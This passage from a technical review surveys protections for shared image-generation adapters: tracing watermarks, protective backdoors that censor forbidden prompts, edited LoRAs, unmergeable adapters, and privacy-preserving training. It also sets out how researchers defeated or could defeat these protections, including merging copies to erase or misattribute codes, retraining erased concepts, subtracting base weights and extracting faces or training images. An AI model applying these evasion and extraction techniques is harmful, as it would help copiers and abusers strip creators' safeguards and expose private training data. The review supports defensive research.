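A concept can also use several word vectors, and Feng and colleagues suggest spreading the code over them, though they did not test this. Few concepts will need a million codes, because codes only have to differ among downloaders of the same concept and many models have fewer than 200 downloads. The 255-user limit matters most for popular concepts, which also have the most people who might misuse them.

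### Putting the code into a LoRA

LoRAs have far more room for a code than a single vector does. *AquaLoRA* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), which has the same lead author as the concept watermark, uses a LoRA to mark complete customised models. Earlier methods often placed the mark in the autoencoder's image decoder or the sampling procedure, but anyone running a model at home can replace either part and hardly change the pictures. *AquaLoRA* therefore puts the mark in the denoising network, which holds what makes the customised model worth having.

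They first trained a pair of networks to add a faint pattern to the latent and to read a 48-bit code back from the picture. Then they trained a LoRA to make the denoising network produce the same pattern by itself. To avoid training a new LoRA for every code, they added a third matrix, S, between the two thin ones:

ΔW = BSA

Only the diagonal entries of S are non-zero, and each scales one of the LoRA's direction pairs. The code determines these entries, so a new user needs only a new S. The LoRA is then merged into the model's weights so that nobody can simply unload it. Training took about 55 hours on one graphics card, mostly for the pattern. In tests on 25 customised models from Civitai, the decoder read 94.8% of bits correctly.

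With 48 bits, the hub can tolerate a few errors by accepting an approximate match. *AquaLoRA* requires at least 41 of the 48 bits to match, so that a random code passes at most once in a million tries. That rate applies when the hub checks against a single user's code. If it compares a random code with a million users' codes, the chance that at least one matches is about 27%. Requiring 47 matching bits lowers that chance to below one in a million, but fewer marked pictures would then pass. *AquaLoRA*'s decoder read 95.8% of bits correctly on plain Stable Diffusion, and at that accuracy only about 40% of marked pictures would pass if errors are independent.

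*AuthenLoRA* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to LoRAs, the files that people most often share. It trains the style and the mark together in a single LoRA and uses a matrix like S to change the code, so that every licensed user can receive a personal copy. In tests on an anime character, a realistic portrait, an art style and a clothing design, the decoder read 98.85% of bits correctly. At that accuracy, about 89% of pictures would pass the 47-bit threshold, again assuming independent errors. After common kinds of image damage, accuracy fell as the codes got longer, from 95.3% with 48 bits to 90.7% with 80 and 88.4% with 100.

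The mark also needs space in the file. The main version of *AuthenLoRA* has rank 320 and is 413 megabytes, several times the size of a typical image adapter. An 83-megabyte version at rank 64 still reached 94.8% accuracy, but at rank 32 accuracy fell to 58.3%, close to guessing. The method therefore doesn't work for very small LoRAs.

Shi and colleagues also report that their decoder wrongly found a mark in 1.15% of clean images, compared with 100% for several older methods. The test puts the older methods at a disadvantage because it counts a picture as marked unless the decoder returns all zeros or all ones, and decoders not trained to do this naturally return a mixture. A hub that checks codes against a list of users would ignore most of these mixtures, since 48 bits allow about 281 trillion codes.

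### Merging and fine-tuning

Downloaders routinely combine adapters, so a watermark has to survive ordinary use as well as attacks. In the *AquaLoRA* tests, accuracy stayed between 92.6% and 93.9% with an unmarked style or character LoRA added to the marked model. In *AuthenLoRA*, accuracy stayed above 90% after merging with five style LoRAs from Civitai. Both results exceed the roughly 85% that a 41-bit threshold requires, but 90% accuracy would rarely be enough to identify one user among a million.

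*LoRA-Key* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate watermark LoRA and adds it to each file that a creator releases. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 94.4% as the number of combined LoRAs rose from one to five. It averaged 96.1% on six kinds of LoRA made by other people and shared on sites such as Civitai and Hugging Face. The team also retested competing methods on LoRAs of particular subjects and got 94.3% for *AuthenLoRA* and 86.4% for *AquaLoRA*, well below the figures their inventors reported. The set-ups differ, but the gap is a reason to treat each team's results for its own method as a best case.

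The code in *LoRA-Key* identifies the creator, so the illustrator could use it to confirm that a print came from their LoRA, but not to find out who made the print. Adapting the method to trace downloaders would take a lot of training time. A watermark LoRA takes 4.82 hours to train, which is modest for a creator who does it once, but training one for each of 255 downloaders would take more than 1,200 hours.

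| Method | What carries the code | Whom the code identifies | Code length | Bits read correctly | With other LoRAs added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues (concept watermark) | Textual inversion | Downloader | 8 bits | 99.7% | No test |
| *AquaLoRA* | Complete customised model | Holder of the copy | 48 bits | 95.8% | 92.6% to 93.9% with one |
| *AuthenLoRA* | Style LoRA | Licensed user | 48 bits | 98.9% | Over 90% with five |
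| *LoRA-Key* | Extra LoRA added to the creator's own | Creator | 48 bits | 98.2% | 94.4% with five in all |

There is less evidence on fine-tuning, where someone trains the marked file further to remove the code. *AquaLoRA* reports that retraining one marked model on ordinary photographs made the mark fade along with the model's style. The paper argues that attackers have only generic pictures to train on, because creators rarely publish their training sets. But if an illustrator has an online portfolio, an attacker could retrain on those drawings, which might remove the mark and keep the style.

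*AuthenLoRA*'s tests of changes to the file cover merging, deleting small weights and storing the numbers less precisely, but not further training. *LoRA-Key*'s fine-tuning test loads the marked LoRA into three base models that other people had already fine-tuned, and accuracy was 90.7% to 94.0%. That is good evidence about ordinary use with different base models, but it does not show what happens when an attacker retrains the LoRA itself.

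### Removing a code or blaming someone else

Attackers can also alter the pictures. Passing a marked picture through another diffusion model, which redraws its fine detail, reduced detection to about 78% for *AuthenLoRA* and 75% for *AquaLoRA* in the harder version of each paper's test. *AquaLoRA* also acknowledges that, because it uses the same pattern for every picture with a given code, someone who collected enough of those pictures could estimate the pattern, although it expects this to be difficult in practice. That person could in principle add the pattern to other pictures, so a match would not prove that the account holder made the picture.

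Tracing also creates a new risk, because downloaders who hold different copies of the same file can combine them. When *AquaLoRA* averaged two marked models, the merged model kept the bits on which both codes agreed, and the others came out at random. Two random 48-bit codes agree on about 24 bits. The merged model's code would keep those and match each downloader's code on about half of the rest, for a total of about 36 bits. That is below the threshold of 41, so the hub would probably identify neither downloader.

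The consequences could be worse with short codes. Suppose two people average textual inversions whose eight-bit codes differ in four places, and the bits behave in the same way. The decoder could then return any of 16 codes, 14 of which would belong to other people or to nobody. If the hub had issued nearly all its codes, an innocent user would usually be blamed. Feng and colleagues did not test combined copies, so this is only a projection from the results for complete models.

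Fei and colleagues designed a defence to make combined copies useless. They put the code in extra layers of the image decoder, then shuffle and rescale the numbers in those layers differently for each user, without changing the user's own pictures. Averaging two copies mixes numbers that no longer correspond. With Stable Diffusion 2, combining two copies raised a standard measure of image error from 23 to 79, which the researchers describe as a severe loss of usefulness.

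The defence protects complete models and does not carry over easily to adapters. A LoRA doesn't include an image decoder, and *AquaLoRA* shows that people can swap the decoder without losing much. Shuffling the LoRA's own matrices would not help, because anyone can multiply them and average the products.

### Use on real hubs

None of these papers reports that Civitai, Hugging Face or any other hub has issued coded copies to downloaders. *AquaLoRA* only suggests that a large platform such as Civitai could adopt its method. Researchers have tested marks on files taken from hubs, but have not published a trial in which a hub issues codes, receives a complaint and traces a real user. The published error rates therefore come from pictures the researchers made, with settings they chose.

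Some related watermarks have other purposes. *LoRAGuard* (2025) plants a distinctive behaviour in a LoRA so that its owner can check whether a suspect model contains the LoRA. This may help prove ownership but does not identify the user. *Watermarking Visual Concepts for Diffusion Models* (2024) ties a mark to one DreamBooth concept, whereas most methods mark everything a model generates.

A hub could trace users more easily when it generates the pictures itself. *Beyond Semantic Prompts* (2026) describes a model trained to turn designated words in its prompt into a watermark. Before generation, the company running the model adds words that encode the user's account number. This would suit a service such as Civitai's generator, where the user never handles the complete prompt. Someone who runs the model at home can leave the words out.

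## Experiments with editing adapters to block misuse

A watermark helps only after someone has misused a concept and the resulting picture has been found. Other researchers edit the file before its release so that it still reproduces the illustrator's style but fails when a prompt asks for something the illustrator has ruled out. This method doesn't require a record of who downloaded each file.

### Words that switch a concept off

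Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Textual Inversion for Concept Censorship*, used a backdoor to block misuse of shared concepts. The publisher plants the backdoor, and a forbidden word in the prompt triggers it. With their Eiffel Tower concept, a prompt for an artwork of the tower works as usual, but a prompt for the tower "on fire", which someone might use to support a rumour, produces a red teapot.

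Wu and colleagues added a second term to the usual textual inversion loss, with one part for each forbidden word:

v* = arg min over v of E ‖ε − f(zₜ, t, c(y))‖² + λ Σᵢ E ‖ε − f(z′ₜ, t, c(y + wᵢ))‖²

In the new term, wᵢ is a forbidden word added to the caption, z′ₜ is the noisy latent of an unrelated decoy picture such as the teapot, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The same vector has to hold both the concept and the decoys.

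With ten forbidden words, training on this loss takes about 5.5 times as long as usual. To save time, Wu and colleagues trained on a picture of the concept half the time, on average, and otherwise on the decoy for a randomly chosen forbidden word. They used five pictures of each concept and two of each decoy.

Researchers tested protection against four kinds of misuse: rumours, sexual images, illegal activity and shocking content. People looked at pictures made from forbidden prompts, and the protection counted as successful if a picture did not match its prompt. With protected concepts, 99% to 100% of pictures did not match, compared with 2% to 23% with ordinary ones.

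The same team's fuller version, *THEMIS* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), had 100 people judge the pictures. On a newer model, Stable Diffusion 2.1, protection succeeded for 95% to 100% of pictures. Ordinary concepts scored 14% to 47% on that model, so the base model often failed at these prompts anyway, and the backdoor accounts only for the difference.

### Synonyms and retraining

Someone who finds "fire" blocked can try "blazing", so in *THEMIS* the publisher sorts forbidden words into groups with similar meanings and gives each group its own decoy. Protection was 94% to 100% with three groups, built around burning, rebellion and catastrophe. Misspellings such as "fyre" and "neked" also triggered the backdoor 89% to 95% of the time, because the text encoder places them close to the correct words. Protection was weaker for synonyms further from the listed word, so the researchers advise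 listing as many synonyms as possible.

A long list takes up space in a small vector. With three decoys, some came out blended, such as an alarm clock shaped like a teapot. The blending is harmless, but longer lists also made ordinary pictures of the concept less faithful. Using two or three vectors for each concept helped.

Wu and colleagues also tried several ways to bypass the protection. SneakyPrompt, a program that automatically searches for prompts that evade safeguards, produced fire, but the tower disappeared from the picture. A newly trained word for fire had the same problem. Retraining the protected vector on its own harmless pictures barely affected the backdoor. According to the team, the vector already reproduces those pictures well, so the loss is small and training hardly changes it.

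That explanation suggests an attack that Wu and colleagues did not try. An attacker could generate harmless pictures of the tower and train a new vector on them, starting from the word "tower". There would be no reason to expect the new vector to contain the backdoor. Wu and colleagues assume that a downloader cannot train an inversion, because anyone who could would not need to download one, but some of the attackers in their tests train word vectors. Feng and colleagues also trained a new concept on generated pictures when they tested their watermark.

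The method also requires the publisher to train the concept from scratch with the original pictures, so a hub cannot apply it to a finished file. Wu and colleagues called for a method that hubs could use without the training data.

### Editing a finished LoRA

*LoRAShield*, the service described earlier that a trusted hub runs at the owner's request, is such a method for LoRAs. The hub edits the adapter's contribution to the key and value matrices in the cross-attention layers until a forbidden prompt gives nearly the same keys and values as a harmless one.

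Let ΔW = BA be the original adapter's change to a matrix W₀, and ΔW′ the edited change. If *c′* encodes a forbidden prompt and *c* a harmless one, the alignment loss, added up over the layers, is:

L_align = E ‖(W₀ + αΔW′)c′ − (W₀ + αΔW)c‖²

The formula includes the base weights W₀, so the edited adapter also has to counteract the base model's ability to generate the forbidden subject. The edit can therefore suppress nudity even though the illustrator's adapter was never trained to generate it.

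Minimising this loss alone would damage the style as well. Chen and colleagues therefore add a penalty for moving far from the original adapter, with a weight η:

L = L_align + η ‖ΔW′ − ΔW‖²

So far, the edit covers only the exact words in the forbidden prompt. To block similar wording, it should work for every encoding close to *c′*. Searching all those encodings for the worst one is expensive, so Chen and colleagues disturb the weights instead, since a small change in the weights can alter a layer's output much as a small change in the input does:

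min over ΔW′ of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ τ of E ‖(W₀ + αΔW′ + δ)c′ − (W₀ + αΔW)c‖²

At each step, the program finds a small disturbance δ that makes the alignment worse, then adjusts the adapter to work despite it, and ten steps are enough.

This does not cover synonyms that are too far from the original word. A language model therefore supplies five synonyms, which become additional forbidden prompts, and five antonyms, which serve as the harmless prompts. If a word has no useful antonym, the program uses an empty prompt instead.

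The program edits ΔW′ as one full matrix. Training the thin matrices A and B separately is less stable, because the size of each one magnifies errors in the updates to the other. But the edited matrix may no longer be the product of two thin matrices, so the program has to compress it again. Singular value decomposition splits it into a sum of simple patterns, each with a number for its strength:

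ΔW′ = USVᵀ

The diagonal of S holds the strengths in descending order. The program keeps the first *r*, where *r* is the adapter's original rank, and builds the new matrices B′ = Uᵣ√Sᵣ and A′ = √SᵣVᵣᵀ. No matrix of that rank is closer to ΔW′ than the product B′A′, and the largest error in any direction equals the first strength dropped. The downloader gets an ordinary LoRA of the original rank.

### How much the edit blocked

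Chen and colleagues tested three base models, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its popular variants DreamShaper and Realistic Vision. With each, they used four rank-128 adapters, for a 3D-rendering style, a pixel-art style, a cat and Donald Trump. They removed nudity from the two style adapters and blood from the cat and Trump adapters, and made 500 pictures for each combination of model and adapter.

They measured nudity with NudeNet, a program that detects it in images. The score runs from 0 to 1 and appears to be the share of images the program flags.

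| Base model | Adapter | Nudity before editing | Nudity after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 3D style | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Pixel art | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| DreamShaper | 3D style | 0.63 | 0.02 |
| DreamShaper | Pixel art | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| Realistic Vision | 3D style | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| Realistic Vision | Pixel art | 0.59 | 0.09 |

These reductions are large, and Chen and colleagues found that many of the remaining flagged pictures were false alarms. The evidence for blood is weaker. They measured it only with CLIP, and for the Trump adapter on Stable Diffusion 1.5, similarity to the forbidden subject fell from 14.1 to 12.7, compared with a fall from 19.7 to 15.2 for nudity in the 3D style. They acknowledge that CLIP is not sensitive to small local changes, so the blood scores may understate the effect.

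The main tests did not include removing nudity from an adapter of a person, the case that matters most to the people depicted. Chen and colleagues tried this only in the case study with the Chinese actress's adapter, for which they withhold the pictures and give no success rate.

The edits mostly left ordinary use intact. Images still matched harmless prompts about as well as before. By a standard measure of image difference, the edit changed images less than new random seeds did in nine of the twelve combinations. It changed them more in the three combinations with the cat adapter.

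Each edit took 12 to 18 seconds, averaging about 14, and used 0.23 gigabytes of graphics memory. In the same paper's comparison, methods that remove a concept from a whole base model took from about 350 seconds to more than eight hours. At the average editing speed, one graphics processor could edit about 6,000 adapters a day, so a hub could keep up with new uploads. A backlog of 100,000 adapters would take about 16 days.

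Chen and colleagues also tested their method without the weight disturbances and synonyms. Nudity was already down to 0.02 without either, and fell to 0.00 with both. The CLIP score for the forbidden subject, where lower is better, fell from 14.6 to 14.2. However, the full method had scored 15.5 on the same adapter in the main test, so this gain is smaller than the variation between experiments. The extra steps may be more useful against unusual prompts, but the comparison did not include any.

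There is also little evidence about newer image models. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) points out that most concept-removal methods were designed and tested on Stable Diffusion 1.x and need to be adapted for newer models. Chen and colleagues adapted theirs to Stable Diffusion 3, where an edit took about 30 seconds and nearly 1 gigabyte. They report scores for the edited adapters but not for unedited ones, and they report no nudity scores.

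### Hostile prompts and lower strength

To test the edited adapter against prompts designed to evade safeguards, Chen and colleagues used existing collections, including 200 prompts from SneakyPrompt and 931 about nudity from I2P, a set that users wrote for an image-generation site. The edited adapter produced far less nudity than the original.

This is good evidence that the defence works against someone who copies prompts from the internet. It is much weaker evidence that it works against the skilled attacker in the paper's threat model, who has the edited file and can search for prompts that defeat it. This is because the adversarial prompts were written or optimised without access to this adapter. The *THEMIS* team set a harder test in this respect by running SneakyPrompt's search for their own setting.

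A downloader can also turn the adapter's strength down. Suppose the edit works perfectly at strength 1, so that a forbidden prompt gives the harmless output *s* = W₀c′ + ΔW′c′. At strength *a*, the layer instead gives:

W₀c′ + aΔW′c′ = (1 − a)W₀c′ + as

At an adapter strength of 0.4, the output is 60% the base model's response to the forbidden prompt and 40% the harmless response. At zero, both the protection and the illustrator's style disappear. In the tests, nudity stayed low at strengths of 0.4 and above. Chen and colleagues argue that attackers will avoid lower strengths because they want the adapter's concept to show. This is reasonable for attackers who want a faithful likeness, but less so for those who want only a hint of a style.

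### Adding a second adapter

Chen and colleagues also combined the 3D-style adapter with five popular LoRAs from Civitai, all at full strength. The table gives the nudity scores on DreamShaper.

| Added LoRA | Original adapter | Edited adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 0.02 |
| Clothing adjuster | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| Background style | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Traditional Chinese clothes | 0.10 | 0.06 |
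| Shirt-tugging pose | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Celebrity portrait | 0.06 | 0.00 |

They conclude that the edit withstands merging. But four of the five additions also sharply reduced nudity from the original adapter, to 0.06 in two cases. Merging in a LoRA that dresses people in traditional robes is a weak test of whether an attacker could bring nudity back. Only the clothing adjuster, which can reduce how much people wear, raised the original adapter's score. It also raised the edited adapter's score from 0.02 to 0.08, which is still low.

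None of the five adapters was trained on explicit pictures or specifically to undo the edit. A second adapter with change *E* turns the layer's harmless output *s* into *s* + Ec′. To defeat the edit, *E* only has to push that output back towards what the base model would have produced. The adapter could also change parts of the network that the edit leaves alone. The test therefore suggests only that people who mix in ordinary adapters are unlikely to remove the protection by accident.

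### Training the forbidden subject back in

Chen and colleagues did not test retraining, but other researchers have tested it on base models with a concept removed. In *Erased or Dormant?* (2025), DreamBooth training restored removed concepts, which suggests that the removal methods had left much of the underlying knowledge in place.

*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) reports a test on six versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4, each with Van Gogh's style removed by a different method. The researchers trained a small rank-4 LoRA on each version, using pictures from the unedited model. They scored removal from 0% to 100%, with lower scores when a detector found the style more often. After 100 training steps on one picture each, the paper's own method had fallen from 99% to 0%, and four others scored between 1.5% and 18.5%. Only AdvUnlearn,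 which its designers trained against hostile prompts, held up fairly well, falling from 92% to 72.5%.

These results concern base models, and an edited adapter might behave differently. Chen and colleagues expect retraining to damage the adapter's original concept. However, the Van Gogh test trained a second LoRA and left the edited weights unchanged, which might cause less damage. The attacker could also generate training pictures with the unedited base model instead of finding them. AdvUnlearn's result gives some hope that the weight disturbances in *LoRAShield*, which also prepare the edit for hostile conditions, would help, but nobody has tested this.

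*PersGuard* plants a protective backdoor in the base model and adds a loss term so that the model already does well on the training a user would later run with protected pictures. The aim is for the backdoor to survive that training, as the *THEMIS* backdoor survived retraining.

Chen and colleagues concede that they cannot stop an attacker who trains a new LoRA on pictures made with the protected one. Even an edit that withstood retraining would not prevent this. The attacker can then share the unprotected copy, and casual users whom the edit would have deterred can use that instead.

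### Adapters that fail when combined

Some newer work tries to stop people from mixing an adapter with others at all. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape*, train an adapter to work at strength 1 and fail at other strengths. Merging often rescales each adapter, for example by averaging several together, so a merged copy should fail too. If L(s) is the adapter's loss at strength *s*, their method, TRAP², minimises:

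J = L(1) − λ E[w(s) L(s)]

The average covers strengths above and below 1. Because of the minus sign, training pushes the adapter to perform badly at those strengths, and the factor w(s) = 1/s compensates for the weak training signal at low strengths.

The main tests used adapters for classifying images in eight different tasks. Used alone, protected and ordinary adapters both averaged 88.1% accuracy. Merging one adapter with seven unprotected ones by simple addition gave an average accuracy of 48.3% if that adapter was ordinary and 23.1% if it was protected. The protected merge was therefore less accurate than the base model without adapters, which averaged 42.5%, even when the merging strength was the best from a wide range. With further training on relevant data, the protected merge recovered to between 45% and 49%, depending on the method, compared with 57% to 74% for the unprotected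 one.

Jang and colleagues also tested a language model on mathematics problems, but they did not test image generators. For the illustrator, this protection would have a serious drawback, because honest users routinely adjust an adapter's strength and combine it with others. It would also not block a forbidden prompt when the adapter is used at normal strength. In principle it could complement *LoRAShield*, whose protection weakens at low strengths, but the combination would need its own tests.

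Other defences aim to hinder merging by rearranging a finished model's weights so that it works as before but its weights no longer align with those of other models. They suit complete models better than LoRAs, because the rearrangement has to cancel out across all the weights and a LoRA contains only the changes to them. When Jang and colleagues applied one such method, Merge-Lock, to LoRAs, accuracy fell to between 4% and 6% before any merging. Another, PaRaMS, left the LoRAs usable but hardly hindered merging.

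*Defending Unauthorized Model Merging via Dual-Stage Weight Protection* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) reports that its method cuts a merged model's accuracy by up to 90% while lowering the protected model's by less than 1.5%. However, attacks on this kind of defence are improving. *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging* (Guo et al., 2026) presents an attack that exploits weaknesses shared by several earlier methods, including PaRaMS and Merge-Lock.

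*Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (2025) describes language model adapters that scramble the model's internal signals and give a blocked response unless the user has a valid key. The key lets an owner choose who can use an adapter, but it does not restrict what those people make with it.

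## Experiments on copying adapters and recovering training images

Locks and edits limit what people can do with an adapter, but they do little to stop a rival from copying it, since anyone who downloads the file has a perfect copy. The illustrator could keep the file private and sell pictures made with it through a website. Researchers have tested how much people can learn about an adapter from such a service, and how much they can learn about the training pictures from a published file.

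### Copying an adapter through a service

In *StolenLoRA*, Wang, Teng and colleagues (2025) copied adapters for classifiers, which name what a picture shows. The attacker knew the category names, such as bird species, and could send in pictures and read the probabilities that came back, but had neither the adapter nor its training pictures.

The team used a language model to write many descriptions of each category and a public image generator to turn them into pictures. They sent up to 10,000 of these pictures to the service and trained their own rank-4 LoRA on its responses. To reduce the number of queries, one version sent only pictures that were hard for the copy.

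Wang and colleagues measured success as the copy's accuracy divided by the original's. Across five tasks, the query-saving version scored 83% to 97% when the copy used the same base model as the original, and 49% to 76% when it used a different one. The abstract suggests that the best figure, 96.6%, also holds across different base models, but the detailed results show it only for the same one. A hosted service therefore gets some protection from keeping its base model secret, which isn't possible when the adapter is offered for download.

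Returning only the top category instead of probabilities cut one copy's accuracy on birds from 75% to 67%. Another defence trains two adapters to answer differently and picks one at random for each query. It cut an older attack's accuracy on birds from 70.9% to 20.8%, but reduced the query-saving attack's accuracy by only 9.6% with the same base model.

Someone copying an adapter through an image service receives finished pictures and can train on them directly, as Feng and colleagues did in their watermark test. The *StolenLoRA* percentages are for classifiers, so they are weak evidence of how faithfully someone could copy a drawing style.

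### Subtracting the base model

Merging an adapter into a base model hides it poorly if the base is public. The merged weights are W = W₀ + αBA, so anyone who has both models can compute αBA = W − W₀. Suppose one layer has a 3 × 3 weight matrix, and the illustrator merged in a rank-1 adapter with B = (1, 2, 3), A = (1, 0, 2) and strength 0.5:

| Row | Merged weights W | Base weights W₀ | Difference |
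|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5, 0, 2 | 2, 0, 1 | 0.5, 0, 1 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 2 | 1, 3, 0 | 1, 0, 2 |
| 3 | 1.5, 1, 5 | 0, 1, 2 | 1.5, 0, 3 |

The rows of the difference are (1, 0, 2) multiplied by 0.5, 1 and 1.5, so the copier can store it as B = (0.5, 1, 1.5) and A = (1, 0, 2), which is a working adapter. The original strength is lost, but the copier doesn't need it. For higher ranks, the copier can find B and A with singular value decomposition.

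If the illustrator merged in two adapters, subtraction gives only their sum, which the copier can still use as it is.

Subtraction could also remove some ownership marks. In *LoRA-Key*, Wang and colleagues add the same watermark LoRA to everything a creator releases. If the illustrator published a style without the mark and later republished it with the mark, anyone could subtract the first file from the second to get the watermark LoRA, then subtract that from the illustrator's other files. The *LoRA-Key* threat model covers deleting small weights, further training, merging and editing the pictures, but not this attack.

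Keeping the base model secret offers limited protection. *LoREnc* (Ahn, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier attack, Spectral DeTuning, that uses several models made by merging adapters into the same hidden base. Each model is the base plus a low-rank change, so the attack can estimate the base weights they share.

### Altered re-uploads

A copier can also change every number in an adapter file without changing the images it produces. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Protecting Sensitive Data in Image Synthesis via PAC-Private Adaptation for Diffusion Models* that, for an adapter's two matrices A and B, BA = (B/c)(cA) for any non-zero number c, so doubling A and halving B gives a different file with the same effect. Ahn and colleagues produce unlimited further variants by rotating the two matrices against each other. A hub that looks only for exact duplicates would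 miss all of these.

Miao and colleagues put adapters into a standard form for a different purpose. They multiply B and A, decompose the product, and rebuild the two matrices in a fixed order with fixed signs, so rescaled copies come out the same apart from rounding. A hub could use this to compare uploads, though nobody has reported trying it. A copier who trained the adapter a little further or mixed in another one would change the product, and the hub would have to decide how close a match counts as copying.

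### Recovering a face from the weights

Publishing an adapter also reveals something about its training pictures. In *Risks When Sharing LoRA Fine-Tuned Diffusion Model Weights*, Yao (2024) studied an attacker who has the LoRA weights and the public base model but no trigger word, captions or training pictures. Yao trained a network on adapters made from public photographs of 5,000 celebrities. The network learned to turn an adapter's weights into an embedding that replaces the prompt and makes the model draw the adapter's subject.

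Yao then tested the network on people who were not in its training data. A face-recognition program identified the right person in 99% of the reconstructed pictures, the same rate as for pictures made with the trigger word. Two earlier attacks, which search for an input that would have produced the same weights, reached about 1%. Yao's attack reached 88% with only 32 of the adapter's 128 matrices.

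The attack recovers a person's face but not any particular photograph. Yao counts this as a privacy leak, which is reasonable when someone shares an adapter of their own face and relies on a secret trigger word. The attack adds little risk for a typical hub upload, because the trigger word is already on the page.

### Recovering the training pictures

Getting back the actual pictures is much harder. Wu, Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models*, gave their attacker a downloaded model, its public base and, by default, the training captions. Their method, FineXtract, compares the noise predictions of the two models at every step. Training has moved the tuned model's prediction, f′, away from the base model's, f, and towards the training pictures, so the method pushes further in that direction. In its simplest form, the prediction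 it uses is:

f′ + (w − 1)(f′ − f)

The number *w* sets the strength of this push. Wu and colleagues generated 50 pictures for each training picture, grouped the similar ones and kept the most typical picture from each group. A copy-detection program scored how closely these matched the training pictures, from 0 to 1. A score above 0.7 counted as a success by the strict standard, and a score above 0.6 by the loose one.

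| Models tested | LoRA, strict | LoRA, loose | DreamBooth, strict | DreamBooth, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Styles of 20 artists, 10 pictures each | 1% | 5% | 6% | 22% |
| 30 objects, 4 to 6 pictures each | 4% | 18% | 25% | 45% |
| Ten models from Hugging Face in all | 2% | 11% | 13% | 38% |

The paper's headline figure of about 20% describes DreamBooth much better than LoRA. For the artists' styles, a rate of 1% means about two of 200 pictures were recovered. The method did worse with more training pictures, so a LoRA trained on 20 to 30 drawings probably leaks few of them. An owner who trained on a few medical scans or private photographs has more reason to worry, since even one recovered picture may do harm.

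Recovering training images can also help people whose pictures were used without permission. If a stranger trained an adapter on the illustrator's portfolio, recovering a near-copy of an unpublished sketch from it would be strong evidence of that. At these success rates, failing to recover one would not show that the portfolio wasn't used.

### Testing whether a picture was used

A membership test predicts whether a given picture was in the training set. Researchers usually evaluate these tests by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen training picture gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one not used in training. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

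Cha, Murata and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Local Conditional Fit for Diffusion Model Membership Inference*, published a much stronger test in November 2026. The tester has the picture and its caption and can ask the model to predict noise for any input. The test adds noise ε to the picture and measures two things. The error *r* is the model's prediction with the original caption minus ε. The shift *d* is how the prediction changes when another caption replaces the original. The score is:

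v = ⟨r, d⟩ / ‖d‖

A negative score means moving towards the other caption's prediction would at first reduce the error. The model already fits its training images and captions, so these leave less room for improvement and score higher. The test averages the score over many captions and noise levels.

A test for whether a picture was used in training had an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.95 on Stable Diffusion 1.4 models tuned on three collections, with 416 to 10,000 training pictures. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unused pictures, it caught 27% to 48% of the training pictures. On an ordinary pretrained model, its AUROC was only 0.60. A method that uses only finished pictures scored 0.50 to 0.52 on the tuned models, close to guessing.

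This gap makes training images easier to detect in hosted adapters, because anyone who downloads one can run the stronger test, which a website's customer cannot run. An illustrator who suspects theft would also get better evidence from testing several pictures than from testing one. If an adapter's maker had used 30 of the illustrator's drawings, the test would flag about eight of them at the rate in the weakest of the three results, compared with an average of 0.3 if the maker had used none. These figures may not carry over to a LoRA trained on 30 pictures, and unused drawings in the same style could also score high.

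Similar tests exist for language model adapters. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) collects 15 of them and strengthens several by using the public base model as a reference. The tuned model may predict a sentence well simply because the sentence is common, and the base model's score helps correct for this.

### Proving ownership

Recovered images and membership tests concern who owned the training images. To show that someone copied the adapter itself, its owner needs a mark in the file. With *LoRA-Key*, the creator registers a secret code in advance and tests whether a match could be due to chance. A thief could add a second mark to the copied file, and the dispute would then probably depend on which mark was registered first.

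*LoRAGuard* marks a LoRA by planting a behaviour that the owner can check for, and the mark held up well against tampering. The owner could still verify marked Stable Diffusion LoRAs after 100 more passes of training on about ten pictures. The mark also worked almost every time after up to 90% of the LoRA's weights were set to zero, although the generated pictures became noticeably worse.

Marks like these usually reduce quality only slightly, as with Feng and colleagues' watermark. They still work after download but do not stop anyone from using the copy.

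### Training with privacy guarantees

Private training limits what the finished file can reveal. The usual standard is differential privacy, which requires that adding or removing one training picture barely changes the range of likely results. For any set S of possible results, and training sets X and X′ that differ by one picture:

Pr[result from X is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[result from X′ is in S] + δ

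This ε is the privacy budget, not the noise ε above, and δ is a small allowance for failure. At ε = 0.1, adding or removing one picture can change the probability of a training result by a factor of up to about 1.1, apart from δ. At ε = 10, the factor is about 22,000, so the guarantee is weak. The standard method limits each picture's influence on every training step and adds random noise, which degrades the learned concept along with the private details.

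Yao tested two such methods and concluded that neither protects privacy without ruining the adapter, though the scores are less clear-cut. With DPDM at ε = 2, recognition of the reconstructed faces fell to 3%, while the program still recognised 91% of the faces made with the trigger word. But the pictures' overall similarity to the originals fell from 0.88 to 0.73, and Yao's sample pictures of Elon Musk no longer showed his face. With DPGM at ε = 2, the adapter worked well, but so did the attack, at 91%.

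Miao and colleagues add noise only once, after ordinary training. They first retrain the adapter many times on resampled pictures to see how much it varies. If λᵢ is its variance in direction *i*, and β caps how much information the file may carry about the pictures, the noise variance in that direction is:

eᵢ = √λᵢ × (Σⱼ √λⱼ) / 2β

The newer method adds the most noise to the directions that depend most on the choice of pictures. For rank-1 LoRAs of objects at ε = 10, likeness to the subject was 0.352, compared with 0.149 for the standard method, differential privacy. The two methods offer matching protection against reconstruction, but differential privacy also limits membership tests, so the comparison makes the newer method look better than it is.

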